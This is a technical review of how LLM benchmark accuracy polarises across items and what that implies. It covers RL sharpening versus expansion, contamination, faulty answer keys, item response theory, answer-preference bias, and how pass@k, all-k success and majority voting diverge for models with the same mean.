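In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that training can add abilities. They accept that the models in Yue's study became polarised, with accuracy rising towards 100% on some problems and falling on others. They infer this from the published pass@k curves, and Yue's histograms support it. But they point out that errors compound over the steps of a long task, so raising the success rate on each of five steps from 30% to 70% raises the success rate on the whole task from 0.24% to 17%.

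To test the idea, Wang and colleagues invented symbolic puzzles based on algebra, trained models only on single operations, and tested them on chains of two to five. After training, the models reached at least 12.5% accuracy on 22.6% of the chains that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, and their accuracy on that 22.6% averaged about 60%. However, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations that they had already mastered, while the Qwen models mostly did not.

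Part of the disagreement is about what counts as being able to solve a task. A model with a true accuracy of 0.24% on a task has a 73% chance of failing it 128 times in a row, but would probably solve it within a thousand attempts. Raising that accuracy to 60% is sharpening if any positive probability of success counts as an ability, but it is a new ability for someone who can make only a few attempts.

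The prompt can also make existing abilities look new. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model for 100 steps. On 82 held-out problems that the base model had failed in all 32 attempts, training raised accuracy by 18.4 percentage points in new attempts. A model with a true accuracy of up to 9% on a problem could plausibly fail it 32 times in a row, but the gain was well above 9 points.

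However, the prompt in this test switched off the model's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Lin and colleagues then turned thinking on for both versions and gave them 256 attempts at each of 250 hard problems. Training raised average accuracy from 61.4% to 68.6%, but the share of problems solved at least once barely changed, from 92.8% to 93.2%. Much of the apparent expansion in the earlier test came from restoring the long reasoning that the prompt had suppressed. The share of problems never solved did not rise, so the result is also a counterexample to the pattern of growth at zero accuracy.

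The same experiments contain evidence against the simplest version of sharpening, in which training only makes a model's most common answer more frequent. With thinking switched off, the base model sometimes answered correctly on 121 held-out problems where its most common answer was wrong. Training raised accuracy on these problems by 49.9 points, so it often replaced the most common answer.

Lin and colleagues also trained a version that treated the base model's most common answer as correct, even when it was wrong. After 100 steps, average accuracy was still 16.9 points above the base model's, but the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts was 4.9 points lower. On the 82 problems that the base model had always failed, this version gave the base model's most common wrong answer 36% of the time, up from 22%. A faulty reward can therefore make a model more consistently wrong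 on some problems even as its benchmark score rises.

A base model can also improve more by imitating correct answers from its reinforcement-trained version than by imitating its own. When Kim and colleagues trained their base model on its own correct answers, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Training it on correct answers from the reinforcement-trained version raised its accuracy to 74.2%, almost the same as that version's 74.8%. Reinforcement learning had apparently changed how the model solved problems as well as how often it succeeded.

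Supporters of expansion often point to longer training on more varied tasks, and ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, is a leading example. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared it and several other models with their versions before reinforcement learning. They gave most models between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, and OLMo 2 256 attempts:

| Model | Solved by both versions | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
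|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 reasoning plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Two identical models would show some gains and losses by chance, but in roughly equal numbers. ProRL's 175 losses and 48 gains are far too uneven to be chance, while the Phi-4 figures could easily be. Of ProRL's 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. On some puzzles, the first version of ProRL kept its lead even at the largest number of attempts tested, so longer training did expand what it could solve in some areas.

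ProRL's improvements in reliability were much larger. It was right on 96% of single attempts at hard graph-colouring puzzles, compared with 12% for its base model, although both solved every puzzle at least once in 2,048 attempts. This is a large improvement for a user who asks once, whether or not it counts as a new ability.

Other kinds of training can widen coverage more than reinforcement learning does. Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same dataset, either by imitating worked solutions or by reinforcement learning. On Minerva, the model solved more problems with one attempt after reinforcement learning (40.8% against 36.0%), but more with 256 attempts after imitation (66.9% against 55.2%). Worked solutions can introduce methods that the model would almost never find by sampling its own answers.

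### Which changes are well supported

There is strong evidence that reinforcement learning moves questions from middling accuracy towards 1. We would expect this from the group-comparison step, and it appears in Yue's histograms, Kim's question-by-question results and the marks that Chen and colleagues recorded during training. These measurements come from Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics. The largest gains came within the first 150 steps or the first five passes through the training problems.

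The growth at zero occurs in some models but is less general. It is clearest in 7-billion-parameter models after several hundred training steps or many passes through the same problems, and in the long-trained ProRL. It was small or uncertain in the two 14-billion-parameter models, and absent after 100 steps in the 0.6-billion-parameter model when thinking was enabled for both versions. Reweighting the training problems largely prevented it. None of these experiments measured a frontier model before and after reinforcement learning, so they can't establish how much of the polarisation in such a model comes from this training.

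## How the questions and their answer keys produce the extremes

The same model can have a polarised accuracy distribution on one test and a single peak on another. In the 50-run tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracies were far more polarised on MMLU-Pro than on MuSR. The model's training and the temperature were the same for both, so the difference must come from the tests. Several properties of a test can push an item's accuracy towards 0 or 1, and some of them have little to do with the model's ability.

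### Facts a model has or lacks

Some questions only require recalling a single fact, such as a date or a definition. If that fact appeared often in the training data, the model assigns the right answer a much higher probability than the alternatives and gives it in almost every run.

If the model never learned the fact, its accuracy depends on the answer format. An open question has so many possible answers that the model will almost never guess the right one. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that picks each equally often is right 25% of the time. Such a question becomes a true floor item only if the model assigns a higher probability to a wrong option than to the right one.

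The Bazi benchmark, *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules*, separates questions about the rules of Chinese fortune-telling from questions that require interpreting a person's chart. Of the rule questions, 58.8% were answered correctly by all six models and 4.6% by none. Of the chart questions, 25.3% were answered correctly by all six and 13.2% by none. The models therefore all succeeded or all failed on 63% of the rule questions, compared with 39% of the chart questions. The comparison is only suggestive, because the rule questions were also easier and each model answered each question only once.

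In *AssayBench* (2026), a benchmark on the results of laboratory screens in cell biology, Gemini 3 Pro did better on frequently cited screens, probably because their findings appeared more often in its training data. Well-cited screens may also have clearer results, so citations are an imperfect measure of exposure during training.

Facts a model has memorized can help it even when the prompt contains the necessary information. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real people and places in documents with fictitious ones. On reasoning questions whose answers changed as a result, all nine models did worse with the fictitious documents.

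### Questions seen in training

Benchmarks are usually public, so their questions often end up in training data, a problem called contamination. A model that has memorised a question and its solution can reproduce the answer in every run. The question then becomes a ceiling item, even if the model could not have solved it without memorising it.

In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a leak. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on problems from GSM8K's training set, then trained a copy on 660 of the 1,319 test questions. They sampled 50 answers to every test question from both versions. The copy's answers to leaked questions converged on the one it gave at temperature zero, while its answers to the other questions varied widely.

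Leaking half of the questions raised mean accuracy on the whole test from 22% to 54%. If the entire gain came from the leaked half, accuracy on those questions rose to about 87%, which would put many items near the top of the distribution.

Rewording the leaked questions reduced the effect but did not remove it. Hou and colleagues trained another copy of the model on paraphrases with the same numbers and answers, then tested it on the original wording. Per-item accuracy changed by 25 percentage points, averaged over groups of questions of similar initial difficulty, compared with 33 points after training on the exact questions. A search of the training data for exact matches would miss this kind of leak.

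Contamination can also raise scores on questions the model has not seen. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on reworded versions of 125 MuSR questions. They scored 13 to 17 points higher on the 125 questions than models trained without the reworded versions, and 10 to 11 points higher on 125 other MuSR questions. Comparing seen and unseen questions from the same benchmark would therefore reveal only a small part of the gain.

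Another possible comparison is with new questions written for the same subject. *CoEval* (2026) trained a very small Qwen model to memorise 200 public science questions. The model then answered all 200 correctly, but only 74% of 100 new ones. Before this training, it had scored 62.5% on the public questions and 53% on the new ones. *CoEval* subtracts this earlier gap and attributes 16 points of the final 26-point gap to memorisation.

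The effect of a leak can differ greatly between models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the developers of a Greek reasoning model drew their 450 logic questions and their training data from the same collection, and that 175 of the questions overlapped with the training data. Removing those 175 changed the scores of different versions of the model by 0.7 to 22.2 points.

People outside a company usually can't search its training data, so they check for memorisation by comparing a model's accuracy on original questions and altered copies. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) reports such a test of two GPT-6 models on 360 multiple-choice questions with reordered options. GPT-6 Luna's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.2%, and GPT-6 Luna Pro's fell from 81.7% to 79.4%. If the models had memorised the answer letters, both scores should have fallen sharply. But a model that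 had memorised the text of the correct option would do equally well on both versions.

Changing the wording is a stricter test, but the results are harder to interpret. *RePro* (2026) rewrote problems from the MATH benchmark and used proofs to check that the new problems and answers were valid. Qwen 2 1.5B lost 21.1 points on the easiest problems, while other models improved, often because the new wording was clearer. The size of a model's loss was almost unrelated to how much the wording or numbers had changed, so memorised phrasing probably does not fully explain the losses.

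*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence that frontier models have encountered existing benchmarks. It hid parts of test questions that a reader could not deduce, such as the wording of a wrong option. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all recovered the hidden text more often for existing benchmarks than for newly generated ones. This doesn't show how many correct answers depend on that exposure.

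High accuracy on memorised questions may be less stable than it appears. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that high temperatures and long solutions hurt contaminated models disproportionately. This is probably because a model reciting a memorised solution can't recover once it samples a token that departs from it. The models had at most 344 million parameters, so the effect may differ in larger ones.

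### Wrong and ambiguous answer keys

A wrong answer key turns a model's correct answers into recorded failures. Suppose that a model picks the truly correct option with probability *r* and divides the rest evenly among three wrong options. If the key names one of the wrong options, then

measured accuracy = (1 − *r*) ÷ 3

When the answer key for a four-option question marks a wrong option as correct, the effect depends on *r*, the probability that a model picks the option that is actually correct. The error makes no difference to a model that guesses, because its *r* and its measured accuracy are both 0.25. If a model has an *r* of 0.97 and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three options, its measured accuracy is 0.01. Stronger models therefore score closer to zero on the question.

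*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) gives an example of a wrong answer key from GSM8K. The question is how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The correct answer is 240, but the key has 150. An error in MMLU-Pro arose when an older problem was converted to a ten-option format. The problem is to find the length of a falling object's path. The correct answer, 209.1 metres, is among the options, but the key has 198.7.

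Ambiguous questions can have the same effect if the model always interprets them the same way. In another GSM8K problem, the first paid hour of a carriage ride costs $15 and "each hour after that is twice the cost". For three paid hours, the total is $105 if the price keeps doubling and $75 if it doubles only once. The answer key gives $75, but most models answered $105, including every frontier reasoning model that Land and Bikel tested.

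Repeated runs can help find mislabelled or ambiguous questions. Zhang and colleagues looked for GSM8K questions that Llama 3.1 70B got right in at most 10% of 50 runs while giving answers with similar meanings. They found 18 and judged eight of them (44.4%) to be mislabelled or ambiguous. The other ten seem to be valid questions that the model consistently got wrong.

About 5% of GSM8K's 1,319 questions, or roughly 66, are faulty, so this search found only a small share of them. A model can still get an ambiguous question right if its interpretation happens to match the answer key.

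Faulty keys can change rankings because they penalise strong models most. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second place on GSM8K after faulty questions were removed.

The grading program can also create false floor items. During the screening for *Correction or Manipulation?*, a formatting difference put some questions the model had answered correctly in the group it had supposedly got wrong.

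### Finding faulty questions with item response theory

Item response theory estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question from a table of right and wrong answers. In its simplest version, the Rasch model,

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the test taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, *p* is 0.5. When ability is three units higher, *p* is 0.95.

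Truong and colleagues assume that a whole test measures one ability, so models that answer a given question correctly should also tend to have higher total scores. They flag questions whose correlation with the total score, or with other questions, is unusually low or negative. Experts reviewed the flagged questions in nine benchmarks and found clear flaws in up to 84% of them. However, a valid question that needs an unusual skill could also have a negative correlation.

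Land and Bikel use a version with four parameters for each question:

*p* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) ÷ (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The parameter *a* controls how steeply *p* changes with ability, *c* is the probability of success for a very weak model, and *d* is the probability for an arbitrarily strong model. For a sound four-option question, *c* is about 0.25 and *d* is about 1. If the key is wrong, *d* should be close to 0, so accuracy falls from about 0.25 towards 0 as ability rises.

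Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. Some benchmarks had ordinary exam questions, and others required choosing the best of several replies to a user. They first estimated each model's ability from items on which stronger models generally did better. Then, for every item except those on which the models' answers were identical or tied, they fitted one curve with *d* fixed at 1 and another with *d* fixed at 0. If the second curve fitted better, they flagged the item as probably mislabelled.

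Of the 200 items with the strongest evidence, 95% were mislabelled, not counting those on which reasonable people could disagree. Land and Bikel relied mainly on GPT-5.4, one of the 114 models, for these judgements. Removing it from the group barely changed the ranking of suspicious items, but the judgements could still contain errors that other strong models also make.

The method needs many models. Precision among the 100 most suspicious items was 98% with all 114 models, but 71% with only seven. The method can also flag hard questions that have correct keys. It flagged six items in GPQA Diamond, whose keys Land and Bikel assumed to be correct. On these items, weak models seemed to guess while stronger models converged on the same tempting wrong option. Results from many models are therefore not enough to tell whether a strong model's floor item has a wrong key or a tempting wrong option.

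A model trained on the test's labels may reproduce their errors. On flagged items that asked for the best reply, one model built to rate replies matched the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Contamination could explain the gap, but Land and Bikel could not check because they had no access to the training data. A contaminated model could be at ceiling on items where a more capable model is at floor.

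### A fixed preference for one answer

BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests, includes a navigation task in which the model has to determine whether a series of movements leads back to the starting point. The correct answer is "No" for 145 items and "Yes" for 105. A program that always answers "Yes" has no skill, but in every run it gets the same 105 items right and the same 145 wrong. It scores 42%, and its per-item accuracy distribution is perfectly bimodal. A program that always answers "No" scores 58%.

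Luo and colleagues found real models with this pattern on Web of Lies, a task about who is telling the truth:

| Model | Correct when the answer is "Yes" | Correct when the answer is "No" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 of 122 | 0 of 128 | 48.8% |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 of 122 | 128 of 128 | 51.2% |
| calme | 111 of 122 | 118 of 128 | 91.6% |

The records include whether each answer was correct but not the answer itself. BgGPT's results exactly match those of a model that always answers "Yes". An evaluator can detect this pattern by reporting accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and those whose correct answer is "No". Calme's accuracy is high on both groups, so it can't be giving the same answer every time.

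A model can produce such a split even when the question's content influences its answers. In the two-option model of sampling, suppose the content gives the right answer a lead of 0.5. At a temperature of 0.7, accuracy on every item would be 0.67. If the model also has a built-in preference of 3 for "Yes", the content still contributes the same lead, but accuracy becomes 0.993 on "Yes" items and 0.027 on "No" items.

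Luo and colleagues studied these patterns more widely using LSIRM, an extension of item response theory that places models and items on a map. The closer a model is to an item, the more likely it is to answer correctly, given the model's overall ability and the item's difficulty. They measured how often neighbouring items from the same task had the same correct answer, on a scale where 0 means no more often than chance and 1 means always. The value was 0.96 for yes/no questions and 0.37 for questions with lettered options. Answer preferences therefore seem to matter most when questions have only two possible answers.

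The scoring method also has an effect. Items clustered more by correct answer when the evaluator compared the probabilities of option labels such as "(A)" than when it compared those of the full option texts. However, when Luo and colleagues reassigned the labels without moving the options, models kept the same option in 57% of cases and the same label in only 19%, so a simple preference for particular letters can't explain most choices.

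Answer preferences may affect how models rank. A version of Phi and a version of DeepSeek differed by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761, but on 2,158 items exactly one of them was right. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated contribution of answer preferences, Phi fell from 396th to 814th place among 1,348 models, and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th.

The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily better. In a separate test, a similar adjustment made the ranking agree less with the one obtained by scoring the full text of the options.

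### Questions that are hard for every model

On the final Bazi benchmark, all six models were right on 44.86% of the questions and all six were wrong on 8.19% (204 questions). If every question were equally hard and the models' results were independent, models with the same overall scores would all be right on about 14% of the questions and all wrong on about one question. Questions that are hard for one model therefore tend to be hard for the others.

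These figures are much weaker evidence of how consistent each model is. When all six models answer a question correctly, their average accuracy on it could still be as low as 0.61, at 95% confidence. If six models guessed among four options, all six would be wrong on 18% of questions, even though each model's accuracy on every question would be 0.25. The models also answered at temperature zero, so their accuracy with sampling could differ.

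On every Web of Lies item, exactly one of BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma was right, so averaging the two models would give every item an accuracy of one half and hide the polarisation in each model's results. Probabilities estimated with item response theory can hide polarisation in the same way when the data contain only one answer per model.

A question that every model gets wrong might have a wrong answer key. A language model generated and checked the Bazi answer key, and experts reviewed only part of it. Item selection also affected the published shares of questions at each extreme. In the original set of 3,000 questions, all six models were right on 53.2% and none was right on 6.8%. The researchers then removed 508 questions, including 477 that every model had answered correctly, which made the top peak smaller and the bottom peak relatively larger.

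### Tests that have become too easy

As models improve, they can come to answer even a test's harder questions correctly most of the time. The distribution of per-item accuracy is then negatively skewed without a second peak, as in the earlier example with a positive average score gap.

If difficulty in the Rasch model follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a language model's ability is three units above the average difficulty, its per-item accuracy has a mean of 0.93 and a skewness of about −2.5. Accuracy is above 0.9 on 79% of items and below 0.5 on only about one item in 700. The harder items form a tail on the left, but too few are hard enough to create a peak near zero. Adding more questions of the same kind would smooth the histogram without changing its shape.

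Models find some subjects much easier than others. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, analysed the answers of 4,272 models to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. On every question in marketing and in high school government and politics, more than half of the models were right, while on most questions in abstract algebra and high school mathematics, more than half were wrong. About 98% of the models are community variants of a small number of base models, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Even when 99% of the models answer a question correctly, about 40 models may always get it wrong.

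Wrong keys can add a small second peak to a test that is otherwise too easy. If 5% of the questions in the example above had four options and a wrong key, nearly all of them would have measured accuracy below 0.1. Almost no sound question would have accuracy that low, so the new peak would consist almost entirely of faulty questions.

The general-purpose models in Land and Bikel's study all had the same result on 1,685 items, and were wrong on only 27 of them. All 27 came from tests that asked for the best reply. Land and Bikel read these items and judged 22 to be mislabelled and the other five to be matters of taste.

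## What the mean hides about repeated use

A mean accuracy of 70% is enough to predict how many items a model will get right if it attempts each once. If it attempts the same item several times, the results also depend on how accuracy varies from item to item. Two models with the same benchmark score can therefore differ greatly in how often they repeat a success, how often a second try helps, and whether voting over several answers raises their accuracy.

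### Scoring several runs of an item

Suppose that a model makes *k* independent runs of each item. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of them is correct, suits work such as programming, where a user can test each attempt and keep one that passes. All-k success is the probability that every run is correct, and it suits work such as customer service, where each failure affects someone. The formulas are

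pass@k = average over items of 1 − (1 − *p_i*)^*k*

all-k success = average over items of *p_i*^*k*

A user who can't check the answers can instead take the most common one, a method called majority voting or self-consistency. On a yes/no question with an odd number of runs, the vote is right when more than half of the runs are. For three runs,

voting accuracy = average over items of *p_i*³ + 3*p_i*²(1 − *p_i*)

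When *k* is 1, all three measures equal the mean accuracy. All-2 success depends on both the mean and the variance of *p_i* between items, as in the Bank-World comparison of Grok and Sol. All-3 success also depends on the skewness, and each further run adds the next higher moment of the distribution. Two benchmarks have the same all-k success at every *k* only if their distributions of *p_i* are identical.

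Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced all-k success under the name pass^k and showed how to estimate it without bias. If *c* of an item's *n* runs are correct, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only correct ones:

estimated all-k success for an item = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*). Models A and B in the ten-item example both score 70%, but under these formulas Model A has an all-5 success of 0.60 and a pass@5 of 0.78, while Model B has an all-5 success of 0.13 and a pass@5 of almost exactly 1.

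### Three benchmarks with a mean of 0.7

Three invented benchmarks, each with a mean accuracy of 0.7, show how far the results of repeated use can diverge. On the uniform benchmark, the model has an accuracy of 0.7 on every item. On the split benchmark, it gets the same 70% of items right every time and the other 30% wrong every time. On the Beta benchmark, per-item accuracies follow Beta(0.7, 0.3), the U-shaped curve that Wang's one-parameter formula gives for this mean. The voting column assumes yes/no questions.

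| Benchmark | Mean | All five runs right | At least one of five right | Majority of five right | Second try right after a wrong first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.998 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Split | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Beta | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.35 |

Suppose a user asks a model the same question once a day for five days. On the uniform benchmark, the chance of five right answers is only 17% and five wrong answers are very unlikely, so the user has an 83% chance of seeing both right and wrong answers. On the split benchmark, all five answers will be right or all five will be wrong. On the Beta benchmark, the chance of five right answers is 47% and the chance of five wrong answers is 11%, so the user has a 43% chance of seeing a mixture.

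If the user can recognise a wrong answer and try again, the order of the benchmarks reverses. After a failure, a second try succeeds as often as the first on the uniform benchmark and never on the split one. On the Beta benchmark it succeeds only 35% of the time, because a failure is evidence that the item is hard. After two failures, the rate drops to 23%.

The three benchmarks are equivalent for a user who asks five different questions. If the questions are drawn at random from a large benchmark, each has a 70% chance of being answered correctly, independently of the others. The chance that all five answers are right is 0.7^5, or 17%, on all three benchmarks.

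Raising the mean to the power *k* therefore gives the chance of answering *k* different questions correctly, but it usually misstates the chance that *k* runs of the same question all succeed. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a 70% success rate on a flight rebooking task, for which pass@3 is about 97% and all-3 success is 34.3%. Those figures are right for a single task with a *p_i* of 0.7. If 70% were the average over a benchmark, all-3 success could be anywhere from 34.3% to 70%, and pass@3 from 70% to 97.3%. The uniform benchmark gives 34.3% for all-3 success and 97.3% for pass@3, while the split benchmark gives 70% for both.

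### When voting lowers accuracy

Voting makes the model's most common answer even more common. On a yes/no item, a vote of five runs is right 94% of the time if the model's accuracy on that item is 0.8, but only 16% of the time if it is 0.3. On a question with more options, the correct answer can win with less than half of the runs, as long as no single wrong answer is more frequent.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a guarantee for how quickly this happens. If an item has *A* possible answers and the most common one leads the next by a margin *γ*, then *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) shows that a vote of *K* runs returns the leader with a probability of at least

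1 − (*A* − 1) exp(−*K* *γ*² ÷ 2)

With four options and a lead of 50 percentage points, 33 runs guarantee the leading answer at least 95% of the time. With a lead of 10 points, the formula gives 819 runs, although fewer would usually be enough.

As the number of runs grows, voting accuracy approaches the share of items whose most common answer is correct. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this limit the modal ceiling. If all three invented benchmarks consisted of yes/no questions, the ceiling would be 100% for the uniform benchmark, 70% for the split one and 73% for the Beta one. Voting would help a lot on the uniform benchmark and hardly at all on the other two.

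Voting can also help at first and then do harm. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, constructs five sets of yes/no items, each with a mean accuracy of 75%, on which voting accuracy stays flat, falls, rises slowly, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. In another example, accuracy is 0.8 on 60% of items and 0.3 on the other 40%, so a single run is right 60% of the time on average. Voting over five runs raises this to 63%, but with many more runs it returns to 60%. Voting accuracy on the 0.8 items rises quickly toward 100%, while on the 0.3 items it falls more slowly toward zero because 0.3 is closer to an even split.

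Liu proves that voting results alone can't always identify the distribution, even with an unlimited number of runs. If every item has an accuracy of 0.5, voting is right 50% of the time however many runs it uses. The same is true if the model always gets half the items right and the other half wrong. All-5 success would distinguish these two cases, because it is 3% in the first and 50% in the second.

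Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured the harm from voting on GPQA Diamond by sampling about 64 answers per question from two small, older models. Voting over 64 answers raised mean accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama 3 8B, but it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The mean could still rise because a question with 15% accuracy can lose at most 15 points, while one with 40% accuracy gains 60 if the correct answer always wins the vote. Some of the losses were very small, but the worst question lost 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama.

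Voting only on the questions where the correct answer leads would help, but a user doesn't know which those are. Bahuguna tried accepting the leading answer when at least 75% of eight runs agreed and voting over 64 runs otherwise. This saved about a third of the runs, but accuracy was no higher than with voting over 64 runs on every question.

Voting also lowers stronger models' accuracy on the questions that are hard for them. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that voting lowered GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy by 9 percentage points on 37 GPQA questions where its accuracy was about 13%. Voting still improved its overall accuracy because easier questions outnumbered the hard ones.

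A correct answer counts towards pass@k even if it loses the majority vote. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models answered 150 questions 16 times each. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, but at least one of the 16 answers was right in 87.7%, so a perfect checker could have corrected 43% of the wrong votes. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) found a similar gap, with majority-vote accuracy levelling off after relatively few samples while pass@k kept rising.

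### GPT-4o at three thresholds

Another way to summarise repeated runs is to count the items on which a model reaches a required accuracy. Meincke and colleagues did this with their 100 runs of every GPQA Diamond question. They tested an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now an old model and doesn't reason at length before answering, so the figures don't describe current models:

| Required correct runs out of 100 | Suggested use | Questions that GPT-4o passed |
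|---|---|---|
| 51 | the user asks several times and takes the majority answer | about 47% |
| 90 | the user tolerates errors at a human level | about 36% |
| 100 | the user can tolerate no errors | about 30% |

GPT-4o thus answered about 17% of the questions correctly more than half the time, but not every time. A developer could quote the first figure and a critic the last, both from the same 19,800 answers. The gap also depends on the prompt. Removing an instruction about the answer's format barely changed the first figure but cut the last to about 21%.

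Meincke and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o wasn't significantly better than random guessing at the strictest threshold, because its 30% is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. That comparison is fair only for a guesser that picks one option per question and repeats it 100 times. A guesser that chose again at random in every run would have almost no chance of answering a question correctly even 51 times, so GPT-4o's 30% is far above what that kind of guessing could produce.

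Thresholds also discard information. The three percentages in the table are compatible with any mean accuracy from about 41% to 72%, because for questions on which GPT-4o missed every threshold, they don't show whether it was right in 50 runs or in none.

### All-k success in agents

All-k success matters most for agents that change records or move money, because a later success may not undo an earlier mistake. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on simulated retail customer service, it completed about 61% of single attempts but succeeded on all eight attempts for just under 25% of tasks. If all tasks had been equally hard, all-8 success would have been about 2%. Most of the 25% must therefore have come from tasks the agent completed much more reliably than average.

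Newer agents show the same gap. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each 20 times on 18 models. A run counted as a success only if it left the company's records in exactly the right state, and some tasks also checked the final reply. The table shows two pairs of models with similar means:

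| Model | Mean | Passed all 20 runs | Mixed | Failed all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 tasks | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 tasks | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 tasks | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 tasks | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are less than one percentage point apart on the mean, but Astra passed every run on more than three times as many tasks. Kimi-K3 passed 94% of the tasks at least once, compared with 71% for Astra. A company that wanted to hand over a fixed set of routine tasks would do better with Astra. One that could check each result and safely retry after a failure might prefer Kimi-K3. GPT-5.4 has a higher mean than Astra, yet it passed every run on far fewer tasks.

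The published all-20 figures differ somewhat from these counts because Li and colleagues estimate all-20 success by raising each task's observed pass rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 passes contributes 0.36 instead of 0. They chose this because the unbiased estimate is zero for every task with fewer than *k* successes, which makes it hard to compare models on difficult tasks. But the method overstates reliability on average. For Kimi-K3 it gives 17.6%, while the share of tasks with 20 passes is 13.4%.

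The evaluation also counted technical faults, such as errors from a model provider's servers, as failures. If such faults affected only 1% of runs, 18% of the tasks that the model would otherwise always pass would fail at least once in 20 runs. All-k success with a large *k* therefore measures the reliability of the whole system, including the servers.

All-k success also separates two models that had similar pass rates on Bank-World's single-turn tasks. Rupawalla reports all-4 success of 12.9% for Gemini 4 Argon and 27.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, but notes that these figures can be read as probabilities for new attempts only if attempts are independent and conditions stay the same.

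On some tasks, extra attempts make no difference. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, ran GLM-5.3-Flash three times on each task. Of 48 tasks in one category, the model succeeded on 31.2% in all three runs and on 54.2% in at least one. On 18 tasks in another category, it failed every run.

### Why the hardest items control pass@k

For any single item with a *p_i* above zero, the chance of having no correct answer falls exponentially with the number of runs. If *p_i* is 0.1, that chance is 35% after ten runs and 0.5% after 50. The average of this chance over a whole benchmark often falls much more slowly, following a power law in which every tenfold increase in runs divides it by the same factor.

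Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference by the number of items with *p_i* near zero. After *k* runs, the model has probably solved most items with a *p_i* well above 1 ÷ *k*, so the unsolved share consists mainly of items below that level. Suppose that, close to zero, the density of items at accuracy *x* is

*C* × *x*^(*a* − 1)

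The share of items below 1 ÷ *k* is then proportional to *k*^(−*a*). The exact result for large *k* is

1 − pass@k ≈ *C* × Γ(*a*) × *k*^(−*a*)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Schaeffer and colleagues state the theorem for −log(pass@k), which is almost equal to 1 − pass@k once pass@k is close to 1. They also prove the converse under mild conditions: if pass@k follows a power law with exponent *a*, the density near zero must have this form.

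For a Beta distribution, the exponent is the first parameter, *a*. Beta(7, 3), Beta(0.7, 0.3) and Beta(0.07, 0.03) all have a mean of 0.7, so the mean does not determine how fast the unsolved share falls with more runs. When the number of runs is already large, increasing it tenfold divides the unsolved share by about ten million for Beta(7, 3), 5 for Beta(0.7, 0.3) and 1.2 for Beta(0.07, 0.03).

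Replacing *p_i* with 1 − *p_i* in the calculation shows that all-k success falls in proportion to *k*^(−*b*), where *b* is the second Beta parameter. The items with accuracies near 1 therefore determine how quickly it falls.

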